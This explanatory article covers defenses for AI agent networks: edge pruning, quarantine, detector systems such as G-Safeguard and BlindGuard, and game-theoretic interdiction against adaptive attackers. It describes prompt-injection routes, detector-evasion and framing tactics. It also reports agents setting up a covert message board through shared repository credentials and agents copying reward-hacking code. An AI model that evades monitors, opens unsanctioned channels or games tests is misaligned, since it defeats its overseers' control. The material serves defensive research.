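# Pruning and quarantining AI agent networks against attackers who adapt

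## Agent networks, attackers, and what a security test measures

An agent network is a group of AI agents that work on a common task by reading one another's messages, so an attacker who gains control of one agent can influence the rest. In one family of defenses, the owner changes the connections between agents by removing some message channels, isolating an agent that looks compromised, or rearranging the network from time to time. Researchers usually judge such a defense by running a set of attacks with and without it and counting how many succeed. The count applies only to those attacks. A real attacker may know about the defense and try something else, and the damage can then be much greater than in the test. Game theory gives an exact way to calculate the difference.

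### A team of agents as a graph

An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. In a team, several agents divide the work. The most common arrangement in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) has a planner, which breaks up the task, and one or more executors, which carry out the steps.

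A company might use a small team of AI agents to pay its bills. A web reader opens suppliers' pages and copies out the invoices, a planner decides what to pay and when, a reviewer compares each invoice with the company's orders, and a payment agent has the only tool that moves money. This team can be drawn as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow, called an edge, from one agent to another whenever the second reads the first's messages. (Some authors point the arrows the other way.) The graph has four edges, because the planner and the reviewer both read the web reader's messages, and the payment agent reads messages from both of them. Text from a web page can therefore reach the payment agent through either the planner or the reviewer, even though the payment agent never opens a web page.

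If the owner sent every message through the planner, the planner would be a hub, an agent connected to most or all of the others. Hubs are convenient, but an attacker who compromises one can reach all of those agents in one step.

The drawing contains only the channels that its author knows about, but agents can communicate through anything that one of them can write to and another can read. A defense that cuts edges in the drawing cannot cut a channel that is missing from it. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used their credentials for a shared software repository to set up a message board. After the experiments were halted and the repository wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

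### How one compromised agent affects the others

Attackers usually get into such a team through prompt injection. They hide instructions in material that a language model will read as data, and the model follows them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the version aimed at agents "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to the way agents generally combine the developer's instructions and task data, such as an email or a website, into a single input with no firm line between the two.

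In the bill-paying team, the web reader is the exposed agent. Suppose a supplier's page contains a sentence telling AI systems that the bank details have changed. If the web reader passes this on, the planner receives it from a teammate rather than from a stranger's website. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, attribute the failure to agents trusting each other's messages by default. Other agents may then forward the message, summarize it or store it in shared memory, even though the attacker controlled only one web page. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, what the attacker can reach and what the system takes on trust, and every result about a defense depends on one.

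Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily behavior passes along edges in 12 networks of 256 agents, with no outside attacker. Each agent worked on a programming problem over several rounds and read the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. Correct code always failed one faulty test, and the instructions forbade code written merely to pass the tests. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that stayed honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents with none.

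These figures measure imitation of cheating code that was not written to persuade other agents, so they don't show what a hostile message would achieve. All the networks ran on one model, and the cheating did not last, with none of 3,055 agents cheating on a second problem. The receiving model also matters a great deal. In Vaid's tests of other models, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

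In one of the smaller experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the shared record with its label, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated anyway. Detecting a bad message is therefore of limited use as a defense if other agents can still read it.

### What pruning and quarantine cost

Edge pruning removes message channels between agents. Quarantine blocks everything an agent sends to the others by deleting every edge that leaves it in the graph. For example, the owner of the bill-paying team could prune the edge from the web reader to the reviewer and keep the one to the planner, while quarantining the web reader would remove both. Some systems automate the decision. G-Safeguard, for instance, cuts the outgoing edges of agents it flags as suspicious.

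Cutting a link between agents also stops useful messages. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested teams of six agents running on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They forced one agent to give a wrong answer and measured how often this made the team's answer wrong. Their index of this effect was up to 19% lower when the agents formed a chain than when every agent read every other agent's messages. But when they gave one agent the right answer to a question the team had been getting wrong, the chain was also the worst at passing it on. Accuracy was highest in teams with more links than the chain but fewer than the full network.

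*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) measured the effect of a single edge, the link that carries a team's recommendation to the agent that acts on it. In teams of four, two specialists and a coordinator produced a recommendation about an office task, such as a purchase or payment. The fourth agent, the executor, then chose whether to check the prerequisites before acting, act at once, or do nothing. Zhu kept the recommendation fixed and ran the executor with and without it. Hiding the recommendation cut policy violations from 21.4% to 1.0%. It also cut success on harmless versions of the same tasks from 96.5% to 55.9%, so part of the safety gain came from the executor doing less.

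In another set of tasks, the executor needed the message to learn how to make a required check. Hiding the message in those tasks lowered safe completion from 88.7% to 14.6% and raised violations from none to 10%. Zhu built the tasks to make the message indispensable, and there were only 12 pairs, so they show how much harm hiding a message can do but not how often it does harm. Pruning an edge removes safe recommendations along with unsafe ones. In a follow-up on the ordinary tasks, the executor broke policy in 218 of 219 cases when the recommendation was to act at once, and in none of 713 when it was to check first.

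The effectiveness of quarantine depends heavily on timing. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which a planner gave an assistant a corrupted device schedule. Blocking the planner's output before the assistant read it prevented every faulty lamp command and kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct. Blocking it 15 seconds after the assistant began work prevented none of the faulty commands, and 13 per run went through, the same number as with no defense. Stopping the whole team at that point protected the lamps but also shut down the assistant. The loss of useful work to such controls is called the "multi-agent security tax", a term that *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) applies to both monitoring and limits on coordination.

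### Leader and follower

Cutting routes has downsides, so the owner leaves some open, and the attacker can look for them. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist who described it for competing firms. The leader, here the owner, commits to a plan first. The follower, here the attacker, sees the plan and responds. The follower's best response is the action that works best for the follower against that plan.

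This example uses the bill-paying team again, with invented numbers. For each task, the owner can cut one of the two edges into the payment agent, but not both, because then no bill gets paid. The attacker plants text designed for one route, either through the planner or through the reviewer. If the edge on that route is cut, the attack fails. If it is open, a fraudulent payment goes through 90% of the time via the planner and 60% of the time via the reviewer.

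| Defense | Loss if the attack goes through the planner | Loss if it goes through the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Always cut the planner's edge | 0% | 60% |
| Always cut the reviewer's edge | 90% | 0% |
| Choose at random for each task: planner's edge 60% of the time, reviewer's 40% | 36% | 36% |

Against the defense in the top row, the attacker's best response is the reviewer route, and the owner loses 60%. The bottom row is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. It holds the loss to 36% whichever route the attacker picks, and any other odds would leave one of the routes above 36%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the same order of play in security games, where a defender with scarce resources commits to a randomized plan and the attacker then chooses the best response to it. The attacker knows the odds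 but not which action was drawn for the current task.

The table treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. This is roughly accurate for stolen money, but it leaves out the useful work that cutting an edge prevents, which is a loss to the owner with no gain to the attacker. A study of a defense therefore needs to measure both the loss to attacks and the loss of ordinary performance. Choosing which edges to cut on a limited budget, against an opponent who then picks the best remaining route, is called interdiction.

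### The evaluation gap

Write L(x, y) for the loss when the owner uses defense x and the attacker uses attack y. A static attacker has a method, y₀, that was fixed in advance and does not depend on the defense, so a test against that attacker reports L(x, y₀). An adaptive attacker chooses y in the light of x and can cause the largest loss available, the maximum of L(x, y) over all the attacks that the threat model allows. The evaluation gap is the difference:

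gap(x, y₀) = max over y of L(x, y) − L(x, y₀)

The gap can never be negative. The maximum is taken over a set of attacks that includes the tested attack y₀, so the maximum is at least L(x, y₀). The gap is zero exactly when no other attack causes a larger loss against x, which means y₀ is a best response for an attacker who wants to maximize the loss. A static test is therefore accurate when the tested attack is a best response to the defense under test, and otherwise it overstates the protection.

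Suppose someone tests the bill-paying team with attacks through the planner because that is the stronger route when there is no defense. In this static test, the fixed cut of the planner's edge loses 0% and the random plan loses 36%, so the fixed cut looks far better. Against an attacker who responds to the defense, the fixed cut loses 60% and the random plan still loses 36%. The static test therefore understates the fixed cut's loss by 60 points and ranks the two defenses in the wrong order.

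With real agents, nobody can compute the maximum, because the possible attacks include every text that someone might write. Testers can search for a stronger attack than y₀, and the difference they find is a lower bound on the gap. CAISI did this with the UK AI Security Institute for an agent running on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Attacks that the testers developed for that model succeeded in 81% of cases, on tasks they had set aside beforehand, so the gap is at least about 70 points. Defenses of single models have often failed in the same way once attackers took them into account. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defenses, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

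The gap also depends on which attacks the threat model includes. Zhan and colleagues state that theirs covers faults and misbehaving agents that do not adapt to evade the system, and their results hold within that limit.

### Three ways to adapt, and two things that only look like it

Attackers can adapt by knowing the defense beforehand, by changing tactics during an attack, or by learning over repeated attacks. A defense that withstands one kind of adaptation can fail against another.

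The table assumes an attacker with prior knowledge. How much that knowledge helps depends on what it covers. An attacker who knows the odds of the random plan still succeeds 36% of the time. One who finds out which edge is cut for today's task can always take the open route, and succeeds 72% of the time. The reviewer route is open in 60% of tasks and works 60% of the time when open, while the planner route is open in the other 40% and works 90% of the time when open.

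An attacker who changes course during an attack can succeed without prior knowledge. Suppose the attacker tries the planner route, sees no payment arrive, and tries the reviewer route while the same task is still running. If the failed attempt carries no penalty and the cut hasn't moved, the loss is again 72%. A test that allows only one attempt per task would miss this attack.

Learning from repeated attacks helps an attacker most when the defense is fixed. If the defense always cuts the planner's edge, an attacker who starts with the wrong route fails and can switch to the one that works 60% of the time. The random plan makes a fresh draw for each task, so an attacker with one attempt per task learns only that each route works 36% of the time, even from a long record of successes and failures.

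Repeating an attack can raise its chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing about the defense. When CAISI ran five hijacking attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, though the attacks did not change between attempts. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try. An attack that works 5% of the time, independently on each try, has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 tries. The number of attempts therefore belongs in the threat model.

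An attack can be new to the defender without being adaptive. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Afterwards the researchers tried attacks developed against one model on the others. Some families of attack worked widely, and those that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. Such an attack is new to the second model, but nobody adapted it to that model's defenses. In the formula it is one more fixed y₀, possibly a stronger one than the test began with, so a defense that withstands ten such attacks has passed ten static tests.

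## Cutting off flagged agents: G-Safeguard and its successors

G-Safeguard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a program built to monitor teams of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. After each round, it estimates which agents are under attack and cuts them off before the next round. Three later defenses, BlindGuard, INFA-Guard and SAIGuard, each changed part of the design and used G-Safeguard as a baseline. All four greatly reduced the damage in most of their own tests, but nearly all the attacks in those tests came from prompts written without regard to the detector.

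### How G-Safeguard picks an agent and cuts it off

In the question-answering tests, every agent gets the same question. Each one answers, reads the answers of the agents connected to it, and answers again. After each round, G-Safeguard goes through four steps:

1. It turns each agent's replies so far into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
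2. It does the same for the messages on each edge, merging everything one agent has sent another into a single list. Wang and colleagues call the result a multi-agent utterance graph.
3. A graph neural network, a model made for data arranged as a graph, updates each agent's list using the messages the agent received and the lists of the agents that sent them. After several updates, the list reflects the agent's surroundings as well as its own words. A final function converts it into a probability that the agent is under attack.
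4. G-Safeguard flags the high-risk agents and deletes every edge that leaves them.

If E(t+1) is the set of edges for the next round and F(t) is the set of agents flagged after round t, the cutting rule is:

E(t+1) ← E(t+1) \ {(i, j) : i ∈ F(t)}

This quarantines the flagged agents, though they keep running and can still read the others' messages.

The neural network learns from transcripts in which each agent is labeled 1 if it was attacked and 0 if it was not. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label and p is the predicted probability that the agent was attacked. The loss is large when the network assigns a high probability to the wrong label. Getting these labels requires running the attacks first and recording which agents they hit.

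G-Safeguard always cuts off an attacker one round late. Suppose the web reader in the bill-paying team passes on false bank details in round one and G-Safeguard flags it. G-Safeguard removes the web reader's edges to the planner and the reviewer before round two, but both agents have already read the message. If the planner then repeats the details, G-Safeguard has to catch the planner too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time the system identifies an attacker, the attack has already compromised some of the other agents.

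### What the tests of G-Safeguard covered

Wang and colleagues used three types of attack. In the prompt attacks, some agents had instructions to push the others toward wrong answers on CSQA (common-sense questions), MMLU (exam questions) or GSM8K (school math). In the tool attacks, based on the InjecAgent test set, an attacker agent passed on an instruction hidden in a tool's output. The memory attacks, based on PoisonRAG, put false statements into the attacker's context. Each type used a fixed attacker prompt that did not mention a detector.

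For training, the researchers combined questions with networks whose edge densities ranged from 0.2 (a fifth of the possible edges) to 1.0 (every agent connected to every other). They sampled 800 of these combinations and recorded the conversations of teams running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The training attacks came from the same three families as the test attacks. The tests used chains, trees, stars and random networks, with five models.

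ASR here is the share of agents that behave maliciously or give a wrong answer, so honest mistakes count too. These are the results for prompt attacks on CSQA in a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents:

| | Before any messages | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 29.06% | 38.12% | 44.06% | 45.93% |
| G-Safeguard | 26.88% | 27.50% | 29.06% | 27.50% |

Over a quarter of the answers were wrong before the agents exchanged any messages. G-Safeguard could not reduce these initial errors, but it prevented almost all of the later increase. The effect was larger where wrong answers spread more easily. In a star of DeepSeek-V3 agents, G-Safeguard cut the attack success rate (ASR) after three rounds from 74.37% to 29.06%. A detector trained on teams of eight also worked on a team of 65, where it cut ASR from 50.77% to 11.54%. On the math questions it had little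 to prevent, because ASR without a defense stayed below 20% in every setting.

In one set of tests, where agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, ASR was higher with G-Safeguard than without it. This happened in all four kinds of network. In the chain, ASR rose from 20.83% to 29.16%, and in the star from 16.67% to 25.00%. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. The detector was trained on GPT-4o-mini's writing, so it may have cut off harmless Haiku agents and left the attackers connected. But on memory attacks, it recognized attackers in Haiku teams at least as well as in GPT-4o-mini teams, which is evidence against a general mismatch between the two models.

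### BlindGuard: detection without examples of attacks

Real attackers don't supply labeled transcripts. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained their detector only on ordinary conversations. BlindGuard describes each agent by three embeddings: its own reply, the average of its neighbors' replies, and the average over the whole team. To get examples of misbehavior without running an attack, the researchers added random noise to some agents' embeddings:

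x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

Here x is the original embedding, ε gives a random direction, and α sets the size of the disturbance relative to the length of x. Miao and colleagues used α = 0.8. They then trained a network to place normal agents close together and disturbed ones far away. In use, an agent's suspicion score is the negative of its average similarity to all N agents in the team:

s(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

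where z is the trained network's representation of an agent. The agents least like the rest get the highest scores. BlindGuard flags the top three and deletes their outgoing edges.

It flags three agents because every test had exactly three attackers, a number the owner of a real network wouldn't know. When Miao and colleagues allowed only two flags, ASR for prompt attacks on MMLU in random networks rose from 26.67% to 34.00%. With no defense, it was 41.00%. Flagging every agent above a fixed score worked about as well as flagging three in chains and trees, but in random networks it raised ASR for memory attacks on CSQA from 8.67% to 15.00%.

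Labels help when the training attacks resemble the real ones. For prompt attacks on CSQA in a chain, ASR was 42.33% with no defense, 23.67% with BlindGuard and 19.33% with G-Safeguard. Miao and colleagues also trained G-Safeguard on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless agent, so guessing gives 50%. G-Safeguard's AUC in the chain was 59.56%, compared with 94.67% when its training had included memory attacks. BlindGuard's AUC was higher than the prompt-trained G-Safeguard's, at 73.33%, and its ASR was lower, at 9.00% compared with 19.00%.

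### INFA-Guard: replacing attackers and correcting the agents they misled

A harmless agent that believes an attacker's claim will repeat it, even after the attacker is cut off. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call such agents infected. They define an infected agent as one that the attacker doesn't directly control and that resisted the attack at first but later gave in. In one experiment, they dealt with the attackers but left the infected agents alone. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when they dealt with both groups.

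INFA-Guard's detector, another graph neural network trained on labeled attacks, estimates each agent's probability of being an attacker and its probability of being infected. Besides an agent's latest reply, it uses the change since the previous reply and the average over all rounds, because an infected agent changes its position partway through. It also uses the network's structure, because an infection has to come from an agent whose messages the infected one reads. If an apparently infected agent has no suspicious neighbors, either it is a false alarm or the detector has missed a nearby attacker or infected agent.

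INFA-Guard keeps the network's edges and replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, including that agent's role, memory and tools. A separate language model rewrites the replies of infected agents. In random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents, the attack success rate for memory attacks was 38.3% with no defense, 18.0% with G-Safeguard and 6.1% with INFA-Guard. For tool attacks, the rates were 67.5%, 13.1% and 2.1%. On GSM8K, the rate was 6.7% with both defenses.

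The rewriting model was GPT-4o, which is stronger than the agents' own model and was told to give the correct answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better model answering the question rather than from better detection. Zhou and colleagues also ran teams on Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than GPT-4o-mini, and INFA-Guard kept its lead on CSQA, with 13.4% against G-Safeguard's 26.3%. This makes the stronger rewriting model less likely to be the whole explanation.

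Replacement works well when any agent can do any other's job, as in these question-answering teams. But in the bill-paying team, replacing the payment agent with a copy of the reviewer would leave no agent able to pay the bills.

### SAIGuard: checking a message before delivery

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moved the check to before an agent receives a message. It adds the incoming message to a numerical description of the recipient, and a graph neural network estimates how the effects would spread to the rest of the team, without running the agents. A second network, trained on attack-free conversations, then reconstructs the predicted state of each agent and of the whole team. Its reconstructions are accurate only for familiar patterns, so a large error suggests that something is wrong.

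SAIGuard sets each threshold at the median error in attack-free conversations plus k × 1.4826 × MAD, where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of an error from the median. Shi and colleagues set k to 3. SAIGuard flags a message if the error for the whole team or for any one agent exceeds its threshold. It blocks flagged messages that come from outside. If someone has altered a message between two harmless agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again, without removing any agent from the network.

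Shi and colleagues tested prompt, tool and memory attacks, plus a fourth kind that altered messages in transit. They also included XG-Guard, the system from *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which needs no labeled attacks and examines single words as well as whole sentences. These are averages over four kinds of network:

| Defense | ASR, all four attacks | Accuracy, all four attacks | ASR, memory attacks |
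|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.62% | 63.78% | 51.16% |
| BlindGuard | 20.29% | 76.07% | 39.77% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.36% | 79.52% | 39.65% |
| XG-Guard | 16.51% | 80.13% | 38.99% |
| SAIGuard | 5.37% | 89.83% | 3.36% |

Part of this comparison favored SAIGuard. When it detected a malicious prompt on its way to an agent, it replaced the prompt with a harmless one, so the agent never became an attacker. The other defenses had to contain attackers that were already active. An agent that is malicious from the start needs no incoming prompt, so SAIGuard could catch it only through the messages it sends.

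### What a false alarm costs

Miao and colleagues describe a false alarm in a star network, where every link runs to or from a single hub. BlindGuard flagged the harmless hub and missed the attacker. The attacker's message still went no further than the hub, because BlindGuard had removed the hub's outgoing edges.

Judged by ASR alone, this was a success. But every useful message also had to pass through the hub, so each outer agent then worked alone. That hardly matters for a multiple-choice question that any agent can attempt alone. If the bill-paying team sent all its messages through the planner, the same mistake would produce an excellent ASR while stopping every payment.

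The same problem affects a test that Miao and colleagues ran without attackers. Accuracy on CSQA stayed at 90.0% with BlindGuard in three kinds of network and fell to 88.3% in the fourth. Every agent flagged in those runs was harmless. Isolating them had little effect on accuracy, mostly because several agents do the same work in this task and a majority vote settles the answer. A team of specialists lacks that spare capacity. Shi and colleagues argue that isolation does the most harm when the suspect is central to the network. This is plausible, but their accuracy figures don't measure that harm separately, because a successful attack also lowers accuracy.

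False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when attacks are rare. In a test on memory attacks, SAIGuard caught 99.01% of the hostile messages, and 98.36% of the messages it flagged were hostile. If three in eight messages in that test were hostile, in line with the three attacks per eight agents in the general setup, SAIGuard flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. At the same error rate, it would raise about ten false alarms for every attack caught if only one message in a thousand were hostile, as might be the case in ordinary use. Ten false alarms could stop the work altogether if each one led to an agent being isolated, but would only be a nuisance if each one led to a message being rewritten.

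Another way to limit the harm from false alarms is to check a suspicion before acting on it. *GroupGuard* (2026), a defense against attackers who work together, uses a honeypot, which is a trap meant to make a malicious agent reveal itself. It removes the agent's outgoing edges only after the trap confirms the suspicion. The removal is permanent, so a mistake at that point would be serious.

### Which attackers the researchers tried

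| Defense | Response to a flag | Attackers tested | Attacker who takes the detector into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Cuts the agent's outgoing edges | Prompt, tool and memory attacks with fixed prompts | None |
| BlindGuard | Cuts the outgoing edges of the three most suspicious agents | The same three families | One rewritten prompt and one decoy attack |
| INFA-Guard | Replaces attackers and rewrites infected agents' replies | The same three families, with G-Safeguard's prompts | None |
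| SAIGuard | Blocks the message or has it rewritten | The same three families, plus messages altered in transit | None |

BlindGuard is the only one of the four to test an attack meant to evade its own detector. The test rewrites the prompt for the attack on CSQA to make the attackers' messages resemble those of honest agents. ASR after three rounds rose from 24.00% to 27.67% in trees. The rewritten attack did worse than the original in the other three kinds of network, with ASR falling from 30.00% to 21.33% in random networks. An attacker who had both prompts would use the new one only in trees, so this test implies an evaluation gap of at least 3.67 points in trees and at least zero elsewhere.

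These bounds are weak because Miao and colleagues tried only one rewritten prompt and don't report how well it worked on an undefended team. BlindGuard may have stopped a dangerous attack, or the new prompt may have made the attackers less persuasive.

In the decoy attack, one attacker posted irrelevant text to draw the detector's attention while the others argued for the wrong answer. In star networks, the attack success rate was 35.7% with no defense, 20.0% with G-Safeguard and 17.3% with BlindGuard. The ordinary attack succeeded 50.33% of the time in star networks with no defense, so the decoy weakened the attack even before any defense was applied.

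A stronger test would search for messages that BlindGuard misses. It could start with the kind found in Miao and colleagues' own error analysis, where the attackers that escaped detection had stayed on topic and raised plausible objections. They acknowledge that an attack designed to resemble normal conversation might get past the detector, and they leave that problem to future work. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) gave its attackers more information, telling the corrupted agents the network's layout and how the defense scored them.

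BlindGuard succeeded on memory attacks, which were absent from G-Safeguard's training in that comparison. This is good evidence that BlindGuard doesn't depend on having seen an attack before. The result is weak evidence about adaptive attackers, because this family of attacks predates BlindGuard and so wasn't designed to evade it. A detector that looks for unusual behavior can catch any sufficiently unusual attack, new or old, but an adaptive attacker would look for the least unusual attack that still works.

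BlindGuard's results vary enough to make such a search worthwhile. In tree-shaped networks, its AUC ranged from 85.78% for tool attacks to 59.55% for prompt attacks on math questions, which is not much better than guessing. The math attack was nearly harmless, with an ASR of 10.20% when no defense was used. The tests don't show whether some other attack is as hard to detect but much more damaging.

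### Turning the detector against harmless agents

An attacker might also exploit the cutting rule to remove harmless agents, without needing to spread a false answer. This argument is based on the published rules, not on measurements. G-Safeguard isolates agents that look suspicious, and what an agent writes depends partly on what it reads. An attacker could therefore get a harmless agent removed by leading it to write something suspicious. The best targets would be a reviewer who keeps catching the attacker's errors, or a hub, whose removal would disconnect the other agents.

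BlindGuard's score has a further weakness. It measures how much an agent differs from the rest of the team, so it can flag honest agents once they are in the minority. In a simplified example, a team of eight has three attackers, agents on the same side write identical messages (similarity 1), and agents on opposite sides write messages with nothing in common (similarity 0). Each attacker's average similarity to the team is 3/8 and each honest agent's is 5/8, so BlindGuard flags the attackers. But if the attackers persuade two honest agents before the first check, the three agents that still give the right answer now average 3/8, and BlindGuard cuts them off instead. Real messages are never this uniform, but the example shows why a late check is risky for a detector that treats the majority as normal.

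INFA-Guard could also mislabel a harmless agent. When an agent that seemed harmless begins to look infected, INFA-Guard treats the most suspicious of that agent's neighbors as the source and labels it as either an attacker or infected. The rule sets no minimum level of suspicion, so it labels a neighbor even if all of them are harmless. An attacker that imitated an infected agent might therefore get a neighbor replaced.

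*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) includes a related tactic in its threat model. To avoid detection, a malicious agent gets a harmless one to carry out the harmful action, which defeats simple methods of tracing who was responsible. A rule that isolates whichever agent acted would cut off the harmless agent here too.

Researchers could measure this risk by having an attacker try to get a particular harmless agent cut off and counting how often the attacker succeeds. The damage should be smaller when the defense acts on individual messages, as SAIGuard does, because a harmless sender loses one message but keeps its connections.

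## Choosing which edges to cut when the attacker picks the route

G-Safeguard and its successors act only after an agent looks suspicious. An owner can also remove edges in advance, after working out which routes would remain and how well the best one would serve the attacker. Operations researchers have studied this kind of problem, called interdiction, for about 70 years. Most of their models assume an opponent who sees the cuts and responds to them, so they directly calculate the loss an adaptive attacker would cause.

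### Railways and smuggling routes

Work on this problem began with railways. In 1955, Harris and Ross, analysts at the RAND Corporation, studied rail traffic from the Soviet Union into eastern Europe. *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem* (Royset and Wood, 2007) describes the problem of stopping all of that traffic with the least effort as one of the earliest uses of network flow theory. *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network* (Wollmer, 1963) gives methods for finding the single best link to attack. If the enemy has more trains than the railway can carry, the best target is the link whose loss most reduces the number that can run. If the enemy has only a few trains, it is the link whose loss forces them onto the longest routes. *Removing Arcs from a Network* (Wollmer, 1964) extends the first case to any number of links, and suggests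 using the method to find out how badly road repairs would disrupt traffic.

By the 1990s the typical opponent in this research was a drug smuggler. In 1993 Wood wrote the maximum-flow version of the interdiction problem as a single mathematical program and proved that it is hard to solve. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) studies one smuggler and one inspection point, with both sides choosing at random. *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) develops faster ways to choose cuts that make the opponent's shortest route as long as possible. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) reviews this early work and later methods.

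In an agent network, the owner cuts edges and the attacker looks for a way through. This resembles the smuggling studies, in which the defender makes the cuts, rather than the railway studies, in which the attacker does.

### From the most likely route to the shortest

Suppose the bill-paying team gains a bookkeeper, so that an instruction injected through the web reader can reach the payment agent by three separate routes. It survives the journey with probability 0.8 through the planner, 0.6 through the reviewer and 0.5 through the bookkeeper. (These numbers are invented too.)

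Each route has two edges. On the reviewer's route, say, the instruction gets from the web reader to the reviewer with probability 0.75, and from there to the payment agent with probability 0.8. If the two steps are independent, it survives both with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The attacker wants the route with the largest product, but standard route-finding algorithms look for the smallest sum. Logarithms turn one problem into the other, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Give each edge e the length

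ℓ(e) = −ln p(e)

where p(e) is the probability that the instruction survives that edge. The reviewer's two edges then have lengths of 0.29 and 0.22, which add up to 0.51, and −ln 0.6 is also 0.51. The planner's route has length 0.22 and the bookkeeper's 0.69. A higher probability means a shorter length, so the most likely route is the shortest one. An edge that the instruction always survives has length zero, and a cut edge is infinitely long.

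The same conversion works for defenses that only partly block an edge. A filter that stops 80% of hostile messages on an edge multiplies the survival probability by 0.2, which adds 1.61 to the edge's length. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) uses logarithms in this way for smugglers traveling between cities, where checkpoints and patrols lengthen an edge without closing it.

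Three routes are easy to compare by hand. In a team of ten where every agent reads every other, any two agents are connected by more than 100,000 routes that visit no agent twice. A shortest-path algorithm finds the best route without listing them all.

### One cut among three routes

If the owner can cut only one route, the best fixed choice is the planner's, because cutting either of the others lets the attacker succeed 80% of the time. With the planner's route cut, the loss is 0% in a test that repeats the original attack through the planner. But an attacker who sees the cut goes through the reviewer and succeeds 60% of the time, so the evaluation gap is 60 points.

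The owner can do better by choosing the cut at random for each task and keeping the draw secret. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of cutting the planner's, reviewer's and bookkeeper's routes. An attack on route i succeeds if the route is open and the instruction survives, which happens with probability pᵢ(1 − qᵢ). If one route were better than the others, the attacker would take it, and the owner could reduce the loss by cutting it a little more often and the others a little less. This stops helping when all three are equally good:

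0.8(1 − q₁) = 0.6(1 − q₂) = 0.5(1 − q₃) = v

Each qᵢ is therefore 1 − v/pᵢ. The owner makes exactly one cut, so the three probabilities add up to 1:

3 − v(1/0.8 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.5) = 1

v = 2/4.917 ≈ 0.41

Putting v back into the formula for qᵢ gives about 0.49 for the planner's route, 0.32 for the reviewer's and 0.19 for the bookkeeper's. The attacker succeeds about 41% of the time whichever route it takes.

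No other random plan has a lower worst case, because an attacker who goes through the planner 25% of the time, the reviewer 34% and the bookkeeper 41% succeeds about 41% of the time whichever route the owner cuts. The planner is the strongest route, but the attacker uses it least because the owner cuts it most often.

With k separate routes and b cuts, the same steps give v = (k − b)/Σ(1/pᵢ), provided that no route's survival probability is below v. If the bookkeeper's route had a survival probability of only 0.2, the formula would give v = 0.25 and a negative probability of cutting that route. The owner should then leave that route open and split the probability of the cut between the other two, which holds the loss to 34%.

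| Defense | Test through the planner only | Attacker who knows the plan but not today's cut | Attacker who sees today's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut the planner's route | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Cut one route at random | 41% | 41% | 70% |
| Cut all three routes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

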